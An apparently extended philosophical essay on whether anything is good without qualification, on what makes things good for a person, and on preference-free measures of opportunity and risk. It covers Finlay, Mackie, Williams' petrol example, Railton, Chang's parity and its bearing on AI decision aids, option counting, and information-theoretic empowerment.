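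Sometimes the speaker and hearer both know that they do not share the end in question. In Finlay's view, a person who insists that you ought to do something whatever your ends are is pressing you to change them. A parent does something similar by telling a burping child that nobody burps in this family. Because the child has just burped, the statement is false, and he understands it as an order.

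Things that people call good for their own sake look like a more serious problem, because they are supposed to be good without promoting anything else. Finlay takes the phrase literally, so pleasure is good for its own sake because it is good for the end of there being pleasure. In the formula above, F and e are then the same, and the value is 1 − 0 = 1, the highest possible. The same reasoning applies to toothache, and Finlay accepts that absolutely everything is good for its own sake. He explains that people say it only about things they want others to care about, because saying it would otherwise be pointless. He adds that nothing can be bad for its own sake, and that English speakers never use that phrase.

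The observation about English is ingenious, but people do say that suffering is bad in itself, as Tucker does of the suffering that natural disasters cause. They do not seem to mean that suffering makes suffering less likely, which would be false. Finlay would have to read them as saying that suffering is bad for some other end, such as people's happiness, but people who call suffering bad in itself are usually trying to rule that reading out.

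Gregory worries instead that moral thought may need a separate explanation. A woman who lies awake and concludes that she ought to live differently is not pressuring an audience, yet we expect her conclusion to change what she does. Finlay replies that thoughts can have something like a tone, since people can think sarcastically, and that some of the puzzles, such as disagreement between speakers, do not arise in private thought. Gregory doubts that this is enough, because a conclusion about what one ought to do normally also ends deliberation, which facts about conversation do not obviously explain.

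### How much an end matters

Finlay analyses "ought" in terms of probability too, but he calculates the probability of the action given the outcome, instead of the reverse. Suppose 200 walkers want to stay dry, and half of them take an umbrella. At the rates above, 90 of those with umbrellas and 50 of those without will arrive dry. Of the 140 dry walkers, 90 had an umbrella, so a walker who arrived dry is more likely than not to have taken one. For Finlay, this is what it means to say that in order to stay dry, they ought to take an umbrella. The two groups have to be the same size, because otherwise the result would partly reflect how often walkers take umbrellas instead of how well umbrellas work.

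Evers defines a reason for doing something as a fact that explains why doing it serves an end. In his example from pool, chalk stops the tip of the cue from slipping. That fact is a reason to chalk the cue because it explains why doing so makes the player more likely to pocket the ball.

Evers then asks how one reason could be stronger than another on such a theory. If both reasons concern the same end, the natural answer is that the stronger one raises the probability of that end higher. Suppose that returning a lost wallet makes the finder more likely to feel happy, both because it accords with her principles and because the owner might reward her. The first reason is stronger if people nearly always feel good about acting on their principles but rarely get rewards.

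This answer fails when the reasons come from different ends, because probabilities do not show how much each end matters. If the grower hires heaters before he knows the weather, his chance of saving the whole crop rises from 0.7 to 1, which is a reason to hire them, but his chance of keeping the 30 they cost falls from 1 to 0, which is a reason not to. With 80 at stake in a frost, the heaters would save him 0.3 × 80 = 24 on average, which is less than they cost. With 200 at stake, they would save him 0.3 × 200 = 60 on average, which is twice what they cost. All four probabilities are the same in both cases, but he ought to hire the heaters only in the second.

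Finlay could say that both reasons serve a further end, and making money is an obvious candidate for the grower. Evers answers that such an end is not guaranteed to exist in every case. When morality and self-interest conflict, it is unclear which third end would decide between them. Combining the two ends into one doesn't help either, because a reason may raise the chance of achieving one part while doing nothing for the other, and some ends cannot both be achieved.

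A utility function solves the grower's problem, because it records how much he cares about each outcome. But it does not help Finlay's account of "ought". As Evers points out, if the importance of an end depends on what a person prefers, then a claim about importance is a claim about preferences, whereas Finlay defines "ought" only in terms of probabilities. We normally take "he ought to hire the heaters" to imply that he has more reason to hire them than not, and Finlay's definition does not explain why. Evers does not think the objection is fatal, because someone may still find a suitable account of importance. Until then, the theory is more convincing about what is good for a single end than about what is good when several ends compete.

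### Mackie's verdict

Mackie accepted that judgements made relative to a standard, such as those at flower shows, can be true. But he thought that people also use "good" in a way that is not relative to anything, and that they are always mistaken when they do. This is an error theory, which holds that a whole class of statements is meaningful but untrue.

Pigden, who broadly follows Mackie, suggests that a good thing is one that meets certain requirements, and that the context determines which. When financiers call a counter-revolution a good thing, they mean that it meets their requirements, and they may well be right. A man who says "Good!" on hearing of his professional rival's assassination is using the word in the same way. Moore's use is different because the requirements belong to nobody. Instead, the world itself is supposed to require that certain things exist. Pigden finds this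 idea as intelligible as that of phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning objects gave off, but he doesn't think there are any such requirements.

The following table applies the main positions to the statement "it is good that the war ended" when the speaker does not say for whom or for what.

| | What the speaker means | Can it be true? |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | The end of the war is good in a way that is relative to nobody | Yes |
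| Geach | Nothing definite, until the context supplies a noun | Only once it has a noun |
| Kraut | The same as for Moore, unless she means that it was good for somebody | Only if she means good for somebody |
| Finlay | The end of the war promotes some end that she has left unspoken | Yes |
| Mackie | The same as for Moore, if she means it to be relative to nothing | No, if she means it that way |

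Finlay and Mackie agree that nothing is good without reference to some standard or end, so they disagree mainly about what speakers mean. Asking speakers does not settle this. Suppose an abolitionist says that slavery is bad, and a friend suggests she means that it is bad relative to the end of people being free. She will probably object that slaveholders who reject that end are wrong to reject it. Mackie can take her objection literally, as expressing a belief in goodness that does not depend on ends. But Finlay also expects her to object, because she wants the slaveholders to change their ends. Mackie's reading does have the advantage that it is the one she would accept.

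### The defence of good simpliciter

Cosker-Rowland thinks the critics have the burden of proof, mainly because their view would leave nothing to disagree about in several familiar debates. Some people think democracy is good only because of what it does for citizens. Others think deciding things democratically has a value of its own. Both sides may agree that democracy is a good way of making decisions and that it benefits people, so they must be disagreeing about something else. Philosophers similarly debate whether an equal society is better than an unequal one even if equality makes no one's life better. Retributivists hold that it is good to punish someone who has done something terrible even if the punishment deters or reforms nobody and benefits no one in any other way.

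If Geach is right that good simpliciter makes no sense, the people who believe in these extra values are talking nonsense or have misunderstood their opponents. If Kraut is right that nothing is good simpliciter, they are all mistaken, and we can know this before looking at the details of democracy or punishment. Cosker-Rowland claims only that it would be arbitrary to settle such questions in advance without a good argument, not that equality or punishment is good simpliciter.

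The other reason is that some remarks seem to mean more than the critics allow. "It is good that the Nazis lost the war" seems to mean something different from "the Nazis' loss was good for a lot of people". Critics could object that nobody would say "it was good that they lost, but I don't mean that it was good for anyone". Cosker-Rowland agrees that this would be bizarre, but suggests that the reason is that it implies nobody was better off, which is obviously false. On this view, the Nazis' loss was good for many people and also good simpliciter.

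Some everyday examples are weaker. Cosker-Rowland also mentions people who say it is good that a village keeps its post office open by running it with volunteers, but this could easily mean that it is good for the village. When people say it is good that Britain pardoned Alan Turing, it is harder to say whom the pardon was good for, because he had died nearly sixty years earlier.

These arguments are directed at Geach, Foot, Thomson, Kraut and Ziff, who object specifically to good simpliciter. Cosker-Rowland sets aside views like Finlay's, on which all moral words are relative to ends, and such views can accommodate the examples. On these views, "it is good that the Nazis lost" can mean more than that many people gained, because the end may be justice rather than anybody's welfare. A retributivist can say that punishment is good relative to the end that wrongdoers get what they deserve, and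 an opponent can accept this but reject the end. They are then arguing over which ends to pursue, and there may be no further fact about goodness that would prove one of them right.

Cosker-Rowland argues that if Finlay's reasons for making "good" relative to an end are sound, they apply equally to "ought", "reason" and "wrong". A retributivist then could not say that everyone has a reason to want wrongdoers punished without naming the end that reason is relative to. Finlay accepts this result, but many critics of good simpliciter would dislike it because they want to keep moral claims that hold whatever anyone's ends are.

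It also weakens one of Cosker-Rowland's replies to Geach. Geach argued that if "good" had both a relative and a non-relative sense, it would be ambiguous in the way "bank" is, and it would be a strange coincidence that other languages have words with the same ambiguity. Cosker-Rowland answers that reasons connect the senses. If something is good simpliciter, everyone has a reason to welcome it. If it is good for Jack, anyone who cares about Jack has a reason to welcome it, and if it is a good knife, so does anyone who wants a knife. This account is attractive to people who already believe in reasons that apply to everyone, but for Finlay there are no such reasons apart from ends, so the statement about what is good simpliciter is as incomplete as "good" itself.

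### Building good simpliciter out of good for

Perhaps the two kinds of goodness are not rivals, because one can be explained in terms of the other. Moore tried to explain "good for" in terms of good simpliciter, but neither of his two versions is promising. On the first, what is good for Jack is whatever is good and belongs to Jack. But a stolen masterpiece in Jack's attic may be a good thing that he possesses, and it is not good for him if it sends him to prison. On the second, what is good for Jack is whatever it is good for Jack to have. But it may be good that a murderer has a long prison sentence, even though the sentence is not good for the murderer.

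Other philosophers start from "good for". According to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the point of view theory, what is good for Jack is what is good from Jack's point of view, and what is good simpliciter is what is good from a more general one. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called this "the point of view of the universe". It is hard to say what a point of view could be if Jack and the universe both have one. Jack's includes his wants, and things go well from his point of view if he gets what he wants. The universe, as far as anyone knows, does not want anything. We can imagine an impartial observer of the whole universe, but we then have to decide what she cares about. If she cares about nothing, every outcome is the same to her. If she cares about happiness, an outcome is good relative to that concern, and we have still named an agent's values.

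The remaining proposal is to add up what is good for everybody, a view John Rawls attributed to the utilitarians. This does not require the universe to have a point of view, but it does require a list of whose good to count. The Encyclopedia gives the example of a warning that wearing a certain outfit in the sun all day will not be good for your tan line. Nobody would include tan lines in the sum. The obvious way to exclude them is to count only beings with feelings, but this also excludes the tree on the uninhabited island. Anyone who thinks the fire was bad for the tree, and that this matters, will want a longer list, and the idea of adding does not determine which list is correct.

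The items on the list also need a common unit, which different people's utilities usually lack.

Even if we could solve both problems, the total would not give the defenders of good simpliciter what they wanted. A punishment that hurts the offender and benefits no one else lowers the total, so equating goodness with the total makes retributivism false by definition. Similarly, democracy could never be worth more than its benefits to the people on the list. The total might be worth pursuing, but someone who calls an outcome good although it is good for nobody cannot be talking about the total.

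## Which goals settle what is good or bad for someone?

Before adding up what is good for everybody, we need to know what is good for each person. We avoided this problem in the frost example by assuming that the grower wanted money and was right to want it. But people want things that harm them and fail to want things they need. A person's good might depend on what she actually wants, on what she would want if she knew all the facts, or on interests she has regardless of what she wants. On the last view, called an objective-list theory, things such as health, knowledge and friendship are good for people even if they don't care about them.

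### A glass of petrol

In *Internal and external reasons*, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and has a bottle of petrol that he believes is gin. If the man mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, we can explain why in the usual way, by citing what he wanted and what he believed, but Williams thinks that the man has no reason to drink it and only believes that he has one. On his view, a desire gives no reason for an act if the desire depends on a false belief, or if the agent is wrong to think that the act would satisfy it. The man's desire to drink what is in the bottle depends on a false belief, and drinking the petrol would not satisfy his desire for gin.

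Suppose he has poured himself a glass. Gin is worth 10 to him, going without is worth 0, and drinking petrol is worth −500. If he is 99.9 per cent sure that the glass contains gin, he calculates the expected utility of drinking it as 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × (−500) = 9.49. He therefore thinks the glass is an opportunity, but he is wrong, because nothing he can do with it will get him any gin. The glass is harmless if he leaves it on the table. The risk is that he will drink it, and his mistake makes that very likely.

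This answer is the same on all three accounts of his good. He wants to drink what is in the glass, but he also wants gin and presumably wants to stay out of hospital, and drinking the petrol would frustrate both desires. If he knew all the facts, he would not want to drink it. An objective-list theorist would say the petrol is bad for him because it would ruin his health. The accounts agree because he is wrong only about what is in the glass, not about what matters to him.

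### People who do not want what they need

The accounts give different answers when someone knows the facts and still does not want what he needs. Williams describes a person who needs medicine but convincingly denies any interest in his health. Williams concludes that this man has no reason to take the medicine if his indifference does not rest on a false belief and he could not come to care about his health by deliberating from anything he does care about. For Williams, deliberation includes vividly imagining an outcome, which can create new desires or destroy old ones. He adds that these are strong assumptions and that we seldom know them to be true. We usually suspect that at some level the person must want to be well, in which case he has a reason to take the medicine.

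Some people would insist that the man has a reason anyway. Williams calls this an external reason, and his example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story. Owen's family urge him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but he hates everything about military life. Williams argues that a reason must be able to explain why somebody acts, and the family tradition cannot explain anything Owen does unless he cares about it. If he came to believe that the tradition was a reason to enlist, that belief could move him, but the family would have to show that he could reach it by deliberating correctly. Williams does not see how he could do so unless his existing motives would lead him there, in which case he had an ordinary reason all along.

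Even if Williams is right about reasons, the medicine might still be good for the man who refuses it. Railton (2003), in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, makes a similar point about justice with David Hume's sensible knave, who cheats whenever it benefits him. The knave can agree that his attitude is unjust and still ask what that has to do with him. An objective-list theorist can say that the patient, too, can agree that the medicine is good for him and ask the same question. This is harder to accept than the claim about justice, because it is strange to tell someone that something is good for him but that he has no reason to want it.

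### What would he want if he knew everything?

Railton tries to tie a person's good to his motives while allowing that he can be wrong about what is good for him. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie does not realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, character and surroundings, and who reasons perfectly about how to achieve his ends. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, so Railton concludes that clear liquids are good for Lonnie.

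The test is what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want if he were in Lonnie's place, which can differ from what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself. Somebody who knows every street in the city has no use for a guidebook, but would want a tourist who doesn't know the city to carry one. The liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and circumstances, not because Lonnie-Plus wants them, and those facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus would choose as he does. Value of this kind exists only because there are people, but it does not depend on what they think of it.

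Railton also describes how people can discover their interests without a perfect adviser. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. Later he notices a sign for 7-Up, buys some because it reminds him of home, and feels better the next morning. After several trips like this, he starts to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad. Railton thinks people must have some such ability, since a species whose desires bore no relation to its needs would not have lasted long. He admits the ability is unreliable, and that many people never recognise some of their most basic interests.

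Full information may not make someone want what he needs. If Williams's patient would still be indifferent to his health after learning everything about it, Railton's account implies that the medicine is not good for him. It is also unclear how much authority a fully informed self should have. Someone who vividly knew what every possible life was like would be very different from Lonnie, and might have tastes that Lonnie could never share.

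Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, rejects such idealised desires and bases a person's good on their actual desires. This account has to explain cases like a smoker who spends a miserable month giving up cigarettes and then dies of an unrelated brain aneurysm. Throughout the month he got what he most wanted, which was not to smoke, but the month was bad for him. One explanation is that he would not have wanted to quit if he had known he was about to die. Heathwood instead distinguishes between being disposed to pursue something and being genuinely attracted to it. The smoker was disposed to abstain but was attracted to cigarettes, and Heathwood thinks that only satisfying attractions makes a life go better.

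Another of Heathwood's examples shows that serving a person's goals does not always benefit them. You and a friend both crave the last slice of pizza, and you pretend to be full so that your friend will eat it. You crave it all evening but would not change your choice. Your friend's eating the slice has positive goal-relative value for you, since it is what you most wanted, but you still made a sacrifice. Similarly, a call from the hospital can give a woman the opportunity to donate a kidney to a stranger, as she has long hoped to do, even if the operation will not be good for her.

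### Desires that shrink to fit

Suppose a woman has no wish to learn to read because she grew up in a village where girls did not learn to. A free evening class opens nearby. The class is not an opportunity by the standard of her present desires, because it would take up her evenings and give her something she doesn't want. Philosophers call desires shaped by limited options adaptive preferences. They are a problem for any theory that measures well-being by whether people get what they want, because people who have learned to expect little are easy to satisfy.

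Railton notes that a culture can pass on what many generations have learned about living well, but can also teach people to want things that go against their interests. On his account, we should ask what the woman would want for herself if she vividly understood what reading would bring her. She would probably want to take the class. But she might not, because deprivation may have affected her character as well as her knowledge. If she has learned to find independence distasteful, she might understand everything reading would do for her and still refuse.

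Heathwood counts actual desires even when they are not autonomous, but this need not commit him to saying that the woman is fine as she is. He suggests that someone who counts actual desires can judge an outcome by its total balance of satisfied over frustrated desires, including future ones, instead of by what the person now prefers. If the woman learned to read, she would acquire many new desires that she could satisfy, such as the desire to write to her sister or finish a novel. The class could therefore be good for her even though she does not want it.

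A person's total of satisfied desires can be raised by creating new desires just to satisfy them. Heathwood discusses Derek Parfit's example of somebody who is given an addictive drug and a lifetime's supply of it. The addict wakes every morning with a strong desire for an injection and satisfies it at once, and neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. His total rises every day, but his life gets no better. Heathwood believes that his distinction can handle this case, presumably because the addict is not attracted to the injections. The distinction helps less if the woman's village has nothing to read. She would be genuinely attracted to books that she could never get, so the total would count against teaching her.

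An objective-list theorist can say that knowledge is good for her and that the class is an opportunity whether or not she wants it. But a monk who has given up money and marriage has also reduced his desires to fit his life, and if money and marriage are on the list, he is deprived too. Asking what each would want with full information handles these two cases better, because the monk may have known what he was giving up, while the woman has never had the chance to find out. A defender of the list has to explain why it applies to people who understand the alternatives and reject them.

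### Organisms without desires

Neither actual nor informed desires can explain how a fire could be bad for the tree on the uninhabited island. Denis Walsh, a philosopher of biology at the University of Toronto, thinks that values can be objective and still relative to a particular living thing. Lewis, in *Agency, goals, and perspective*, illustrates this view with the fact that chocolate is bad for dogs. This fact did not exist before dogs did, because it depends on how chocolate's chemistry relates to their physiology. But thinking differently about chocolate cannot make it safe for a dog. Lewis compares such facts to maps. A cycling map shows hills and a subway map omits them because their users need different things, but a cycling map that omits a steep hill is wrong.

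The same relation determines what an environment offers. A small insect can walk on water, a person has to swim through it, and to a blue whale it is a thin medium. We can't say whether water is suitable for walking on without specifying the animal.

Walsh holds that living things have goals, which determine what is good or bad for them. In *From Life-Like to Mind-Like Explanation*, a thesis Walsh supervised, Djedovic (2020) defines a goal as a state of affairs that an agent attains reliably and flexibly. This definition covers more than the states of affairs that somebody prefers, since bacteria that break down nutrients count as agents. A tree keeps itself alive in changing conditions by growing towards the light and closing over its wounds. The fire is bad for the tree because it stops the tree from keeping itself alive.

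Many biologists would object that Walsh is reading purposes into biology. They regard talk of goals as at best shorthand for a complicated story about molecules, and at worst a return to pre-scientific thinking. Djedovic discusses a version of this objection that says we treat organisms as agents only because their real workings are too complex to follow. On this view, "the fire is bad for the tree" is a convenient way of saying that the fire stops certain chemical processes, and does not imply that the tree has anything at stake. Djedovic replies that biology needs the concept of agency, and that if our best science needs a concept, this is evidence the concept describes something real.

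That reply supports the claim that organisms have goals in Djedovic's sense, but does not show that achieving them is good for the organism. The male redback spider often somersaults onto the female's fangs while mating, and she often eats him. A biologist who kept him in a jar with plenty of food would frustrate the goal of his behaviour and probably prolong his life. A thermostat also keeps a room at a steady temperature. Walsh must therefore claim that only living things have goals of their own if he wants to deny that an open window is bad for the thermostat.

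### When one person's goals conflict

Even if we know which of a person's goals count, an event can serve one and damage another. Suppose a university closes its philosophy department, and one of the lecturers takes a job in corporate law. She will earn more but find the work less interesting. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) argues that when we weigh such a gain against such a loss, the event is sometimes neither good, bad nor neutral for the person overall.

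Chang's small-improvement argument starts from two careers, one in philosophy and one in law, neither of which is better than the other. If the legal career paid $1,000 more, it would be better than the original legal career, but it would not seem better than the philosophical one. Yet if the two original careers were equally good, any improvement to one would make it better than the other. So the original careers are not equally good, even though neither is better. Chang calls such options "on a par".

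If the lecturer's two careers are on a par, the closure of her department is neither good nor bad for her on balance. It is not neutral either, because another $1,000 a year would make a neutral change good but would not make this one good. The closure is still good for her income and bad for her interest in her work, and a large enough salary might make it good overall.

A critic could object that one career is really better and she cannot tell which. Chang replies with an example about taste. A person tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better to her than the first, but not better than the coffee. Since she is the authority on what tastes better to her, ignorance seems unlikely to explain her judgments.

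A sceptic might accept this for drinks but not for careers, so Chang also gives a more abstract argument, which does not rely on anyone's judgement about a particular pair. Chang starts with a legal career whose salary is so low that it is worse than the philosophical one, and adds dollars until it is better. Chang assumes that one dollar cannot turn a worse career into a better one, so there must be a salary in between at which the legal career is neither worse nor better. If the careers were exactly equal at that salary, 50 cents more would make the legal one better and 50 cents less would make it worse. One dollar would then turn a worse career into a better one, which contradicts the assumption.

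Other philosophers agree that neither career is better and that the two careers are not equal, but conclude that they are incomparable. Chang answers with an argument about creativity. Suppose that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and that they are not equally creative. Imagine a series of sculptors, running from Michelangelo down to someone with almost no talent, in which each is slightly worse than the one before in one respect. Mozart is plainly more creative than the final sculptor, so the two are comparable. If a small change in one respect cannot make comparable things incomparable, we can work back up the series and conclude that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo.

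*Parity and Comparability* objects to this part of the argument. Believers in incomparability have good reason to be suspicious of it. Chang accepts that small changes can eventually take us from a sculptor who is worse than Mozart to one who is neither better, worse nor equal, and it is not obvious why they could not also take us to one who cannot be compared with him. Alternatively, "better" may be vague, like "bald", and have borderline cases. But on all these views, the lecturer's loss of her old job is not clearly good, bad or neutral for her, unless the only difficulty is that she does not know which career is better.

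Parity is a problem for measuring goal-relative value, because any two utilities are either equal or one is greater than the other. If the philosophical career has a utility of 50 and neither career is better, the legal one must also have 50. Adding $1,000 to the legal career would then raise its utility above 50 and make it better than the philosophical one, but it is still not better. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that parity is also incompatible with representing each career's value as an interval, such as 40 to 60, instead of a single number.

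### Systems that must rank every pair

Chang's workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values* (2025) applies this argument to AI systems that help people choose. Chang argues that current designs allow only three useful results: choose one option, choose the other, or toss a coin because they are equal. Suppose a hiring program compares Arun, who is very productive but a poor problem-solver, with Bing, who is less productive but creative and good in a team. If they are on a par, but the program scores Arun at 71 and Bing at 70, it will treat a hard choice as an easy one. The one-point difference may only reflect the weights an engineer happened to give to productivity and teamwork.

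Chang proposes a fourth result, "hard choice", which would return the decision to people. The hiring committee could then commit itself to productivity, and the program would give productivity just enough extra weight to put Arun ahead without changing its earlier rankings. Or the committee could pick Arun without deciding that productivity matters more, and the program would keep treating such pairs as hard.

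Chang thinks that a commitment creates new value, so an accurate prediction of what the committee would have decided cannot replace the commitment itself. If she is right, people's goals are partly a product of their choices, and even a complete list of their present goals would not settle every future case. Her theory is controversial, but she notes that her design might still be useful even if hard choices result from ignorance or vagueness. She accepts that the design would be too slow for some purposes, and that AI could not make decisions alone in fields full of hard choices, such as foster care and criminal sentencing.

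*The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project using simplified "toy" models, which does not yet show that the approach improves real decisions. In reply to a column by Chang, the education writer Stephen Downes argued that deep learning systems already weigh many complex possibilities, as people do, and that nobody has a clear answer to what human values are. He may be right about both, but a system that combines many considerations into one score still cannot represent parity.

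A designer who adopts Chang's proposal also has to decide when a choice stops being hard. An extra $1,000 does not settle the lecturer's choice between careers. An extra million dollars a year might, but it is difficult to say where between those figures the program should stop asking her.

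## Can opportunity and risk be measured without knowing anyone's preferences?

A measure that ignored preferences would avoid the difficulties of the last section. Nobody would have to decide whether the woman in the village ought to want to read, or whether a legal career is on a par with a philosophical one. Economists and computer scientists have proposed several such measures. Those for opportunity mostly count options, and those for risk use only the amounts of money a gamble might pay and their probabilities.

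### Counting options

The economist James Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, imagines Jill, a new graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. She will become an engineer whether she can choose from a wide range of careers or engineering is the only one open to her, but most people would say that the wide range gives her more opportunity.

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, tried to rank sets of options by how much freedom they offer, without using the chooser's preferences. They proposed three axioms that any such ranking should satisfy. Anonymity requires all sets with a single option to tie, because a person with one option has no choice to make. Monotonicity requires two options to offer more freedom than either of them alone. Independence requires the ranking of two sets to stay the same when we add the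 same new option to both, or remove an option they share.

Only one ranking satisfies all of these conditions, even though they look mild. Suppose we want to compare two sets of possible careers, {nursing, teaching} and {law, engineering}. Nursing alone ties with law alone by anonymity. If we add teaching to both, {nursing, teaching} ties with {law, teaching} by independence. Teaching alone also ties with engineering alone, so if we add law to both, {law, teaching} ties with {law, engineering}. The two original sets both tie with {law, teaching}, so they tie with each other. We can show that any two sets of the same size tie by swapping one option at a time like this.

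The axioms imply that sets must be ranked by the number of options they contain, with larger sets above smaller ones. By monotonicity, {nursing, teaching} ranks above {nursing}. Adding law to both sets preserves the ranking, so {nursing, teaching, law} ranks above {nursing, law}. Since all pairs tie, these three careers also rank above every other pair, including {law, engineering}. The same steps work for sets of any size.

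The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected that three dreadful options are not as much opportunity as three excellent ones. If we measure freedom by counting options, Jill has as much freedom with three jobs that would ruin her health as with three jobs she would love. Four jobs that would ruin her health would count as more freedom than the three she would love.

Foster weakens the other axioms to find out which one is responsible. If we require only that a second option not reduce freedom, the one new ranking this allows is a tie between all sets. If we also drop the condition about removing shared options, we can stop counting at some number, so that a tenth career, for example, adds no freedom. None of these rankings distinguishes good options from bad ones, so anonymity is responsible, because it treats a single excellent option and a single dreadful one as equal.

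Pattanaik and Xu could reply that they are measuring freedom of choice, which they value for its own sake, and that a person with one option lacks it however good the option is. This is a fair defence of a measure of choice. But an opportunity lets an agent attain more of what it values, and a fourth way for Jill to ruin her health does not do that. Foster adds that counting is reasonable if we have no way of telling the options apart. We can usually tell them apart by asking Jill what she thinks of them.

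Even counting options requires deciding which differences matter. Teaching jobs at two neighbouring schools might count as two options or one. Foster mentions a proposal by Marlies Klemisch-Ahlert to measure how dissimilar the options are instead of counting them. This would stop a list of nearly identical jobs from scoring highly, but somebody would have to choose which features of the jobs to compare, and would probably choose the ones that job-seekers care about.

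### Preferences a person might come to have

If we know Jill's preferences, we can value a set of careers by the best one in it. The three dreadful jobs then score badly, but engineering alone is worth as much to her as the wide range, because the careers she would never choose add nothing. The economist David Kreps found a position between these two methods in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). He showed that people who like to keep their options open can be understood as uncertain about what they will want later.

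Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, illustrate this with a diner who does not know whether she will feel like salad or steak. Suppose each is equally likely, and the dish she turns out to want is worth 10 to her and the other is worth 4. A restaurant that serves only one of the two dishes is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 to her. A restaurant that serves both is worth 10, because she can order whichever she wants when she gets there. The extra 3 is the value of flexibility. If the restaurant also serves boiled cabbage, which she would like least in either mood, the value stays at 10.

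In general, the value of a menu A is

V(A) = Σ μ(s) × max u_s(x),

where s is a taste she might turn out to have, μ(s) is its probability, and the maximum is the utility of the best option x in A for someone with that taste. The formula answers Sen's objection, since three dishes that she would hate in every mood are worth very little. But it does so by using preferences, including some that she doesn't have yet.

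Those preferences are also hard to discover. In *Contingent preference for flexibility*, Sadowski (2013) points out that in standard versions of the theory, an observer can't separate a person's tastes from her beliefs about them by looking at her choices between menus. Suppose the diner thinks she has only a 0.2 chance of wanting salad, but would want it intensely, getting 25 from salad and 10 from steak. She has a 0.8 chance of wanting steak, but would want it mildly, getting 6.25 from steak and 2.5 from salad. Steak alone is still worth 7, salad alone 7, and both together 10. She would choose the same restaurants as before, so nobody could tell from those choices which description is right. Ahn and Sarver show that an observer can separate the probabilities from the utilities by also looking at what she then orders, at least if she correctly anticipates her own choices.

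Someone who knew nothing about Jill might treat all possible preferences as equally likely. Foster shows that this can lead back to counting options. Suppose every ranking of the four careers is equally likely, and Jill gets 4 points from her favourite, 3 from the next, and so on. The average value of the best career in a set then depends only on how many careers the set contains: 2.5 for one, 3.33 for two, 3.75 for three and 4 for all four.

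Counting options is therefore the right method for someone who is as likely to prefer an asbestos mine to a classroom as the other way round, which is true of hardly anyone. A person who counts options to avoid assumptions about preferences gets the same ranking as someone who assumes that these opposite preferences are equally likely.

### Empowerment

In 2005, the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future. They based it on channel capacity, which in communication theory is the most information that a channel, such as a telephone line, can carry. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, defines the measure as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions, treated as messages sent, to what its sensors later register, treated as messages received.

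Written out, with A for the actions and S for the later observation, the definition is

empowerment = max [H(S) − H(S | A)].

H(S) is the uncertainty about the observation, measured in bits, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the agent's actions. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could assign probabilities to its actions. If every action leads to the same result, knowing the action doesn't help predict the observation, so empowerment is zero.

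In a deterministic world, the actions fix the result, so H(S | A) is zero and empowerment is the largest possible value of H(S). H(S) is largest when all the reachable results are equally likely. The agent can make them so by picking one course of action for each result and choosing among these at random. Empowerment is therefore log₂ N, where N is the number of results the agent can reach and tell apart.

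A robot on a tiled floor can stay where it is or move one tile north, south, east or west. In the middle of the room it can reach five tiles in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, so it can reach only three tiles and its empowerment is about 1.6 bits. Over two steps from the middle of a large room, it has 25 sequences of moves but can reach only 13 tiles, which gives about 3.7 bits. According to *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018), an agent that maximises empowerment in a deterministic world goes to the state from which it can reach the most future states in a set number of actions.

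The formula for empowerment contains no goal, and *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) notes this about its own version. This makes empowerment useful for robots that have no particular task. A robot that falls down the stairs and breaks a wheel can reach fewer places, so a robot that tries to keep its empowerment high has a reason to avoid the stairs.

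But taking a logarithm doesn't change the order of the numbers, so empowerment still ranks deterministic situations by counting reachable outcomes. Sen's objection therefore applies to it too. A prisoner who can choose among eight doors, each leading to a different kind of torture, has an empowerment of 3 bits, while someone who can choose only between going home and visiting a friend has 1 bit.

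One reply is that empowerment depends on which outcomes the agent can distinguish. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a sensor to select the parts of the future that the agent wants to control. If the prisoner's sensor registers only whether he is in pain, all eight doors give the same reading and his empowerment is zero, which describes his situation much better. If it registers the colour of the walls instead, he might have 3 bits again. A designer can therefore make the measure reflect what matters to the prisoner, but only by choosing the sensor based on what matters to him.

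The designer also has to choose how far ahead to look. A student who starts a medical course can do less next week than a friend who stays at home, but probably much more in ten years. The formula gives a figure for each period but does not determine which period is right.

### Gambles that everyone ranks the same way

Measures of risk can start by assuming that people prefer more money to less, which is true of nearly everyone. This assumption is enough to rank some gambles. One gamble first-order stochastically dominates another if, for every sum, it is at least as likely to pay more than that sum, and for some sum it is more likely to.

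Suppose gamble A is an even chance of winning $120 or losing $100, and gamble B is an even chance of winning $110 or losing $105. If the same coin decides both, A pays more whether the coin lands heads or tails, so everyone who wants more money prefers A. Using separate coins doesn't change the expected utilities, which are ½u(120) + ½u(−100) for A and ½u(110) + ½u(−105) for B, where u is the person's utility for each gain or loss. A's expected utility is higher for any u that rises with money. The same argument works whenever one gamble dominates another, because we can match their outcomes from worst to best so that the dominant gamble never pays less.

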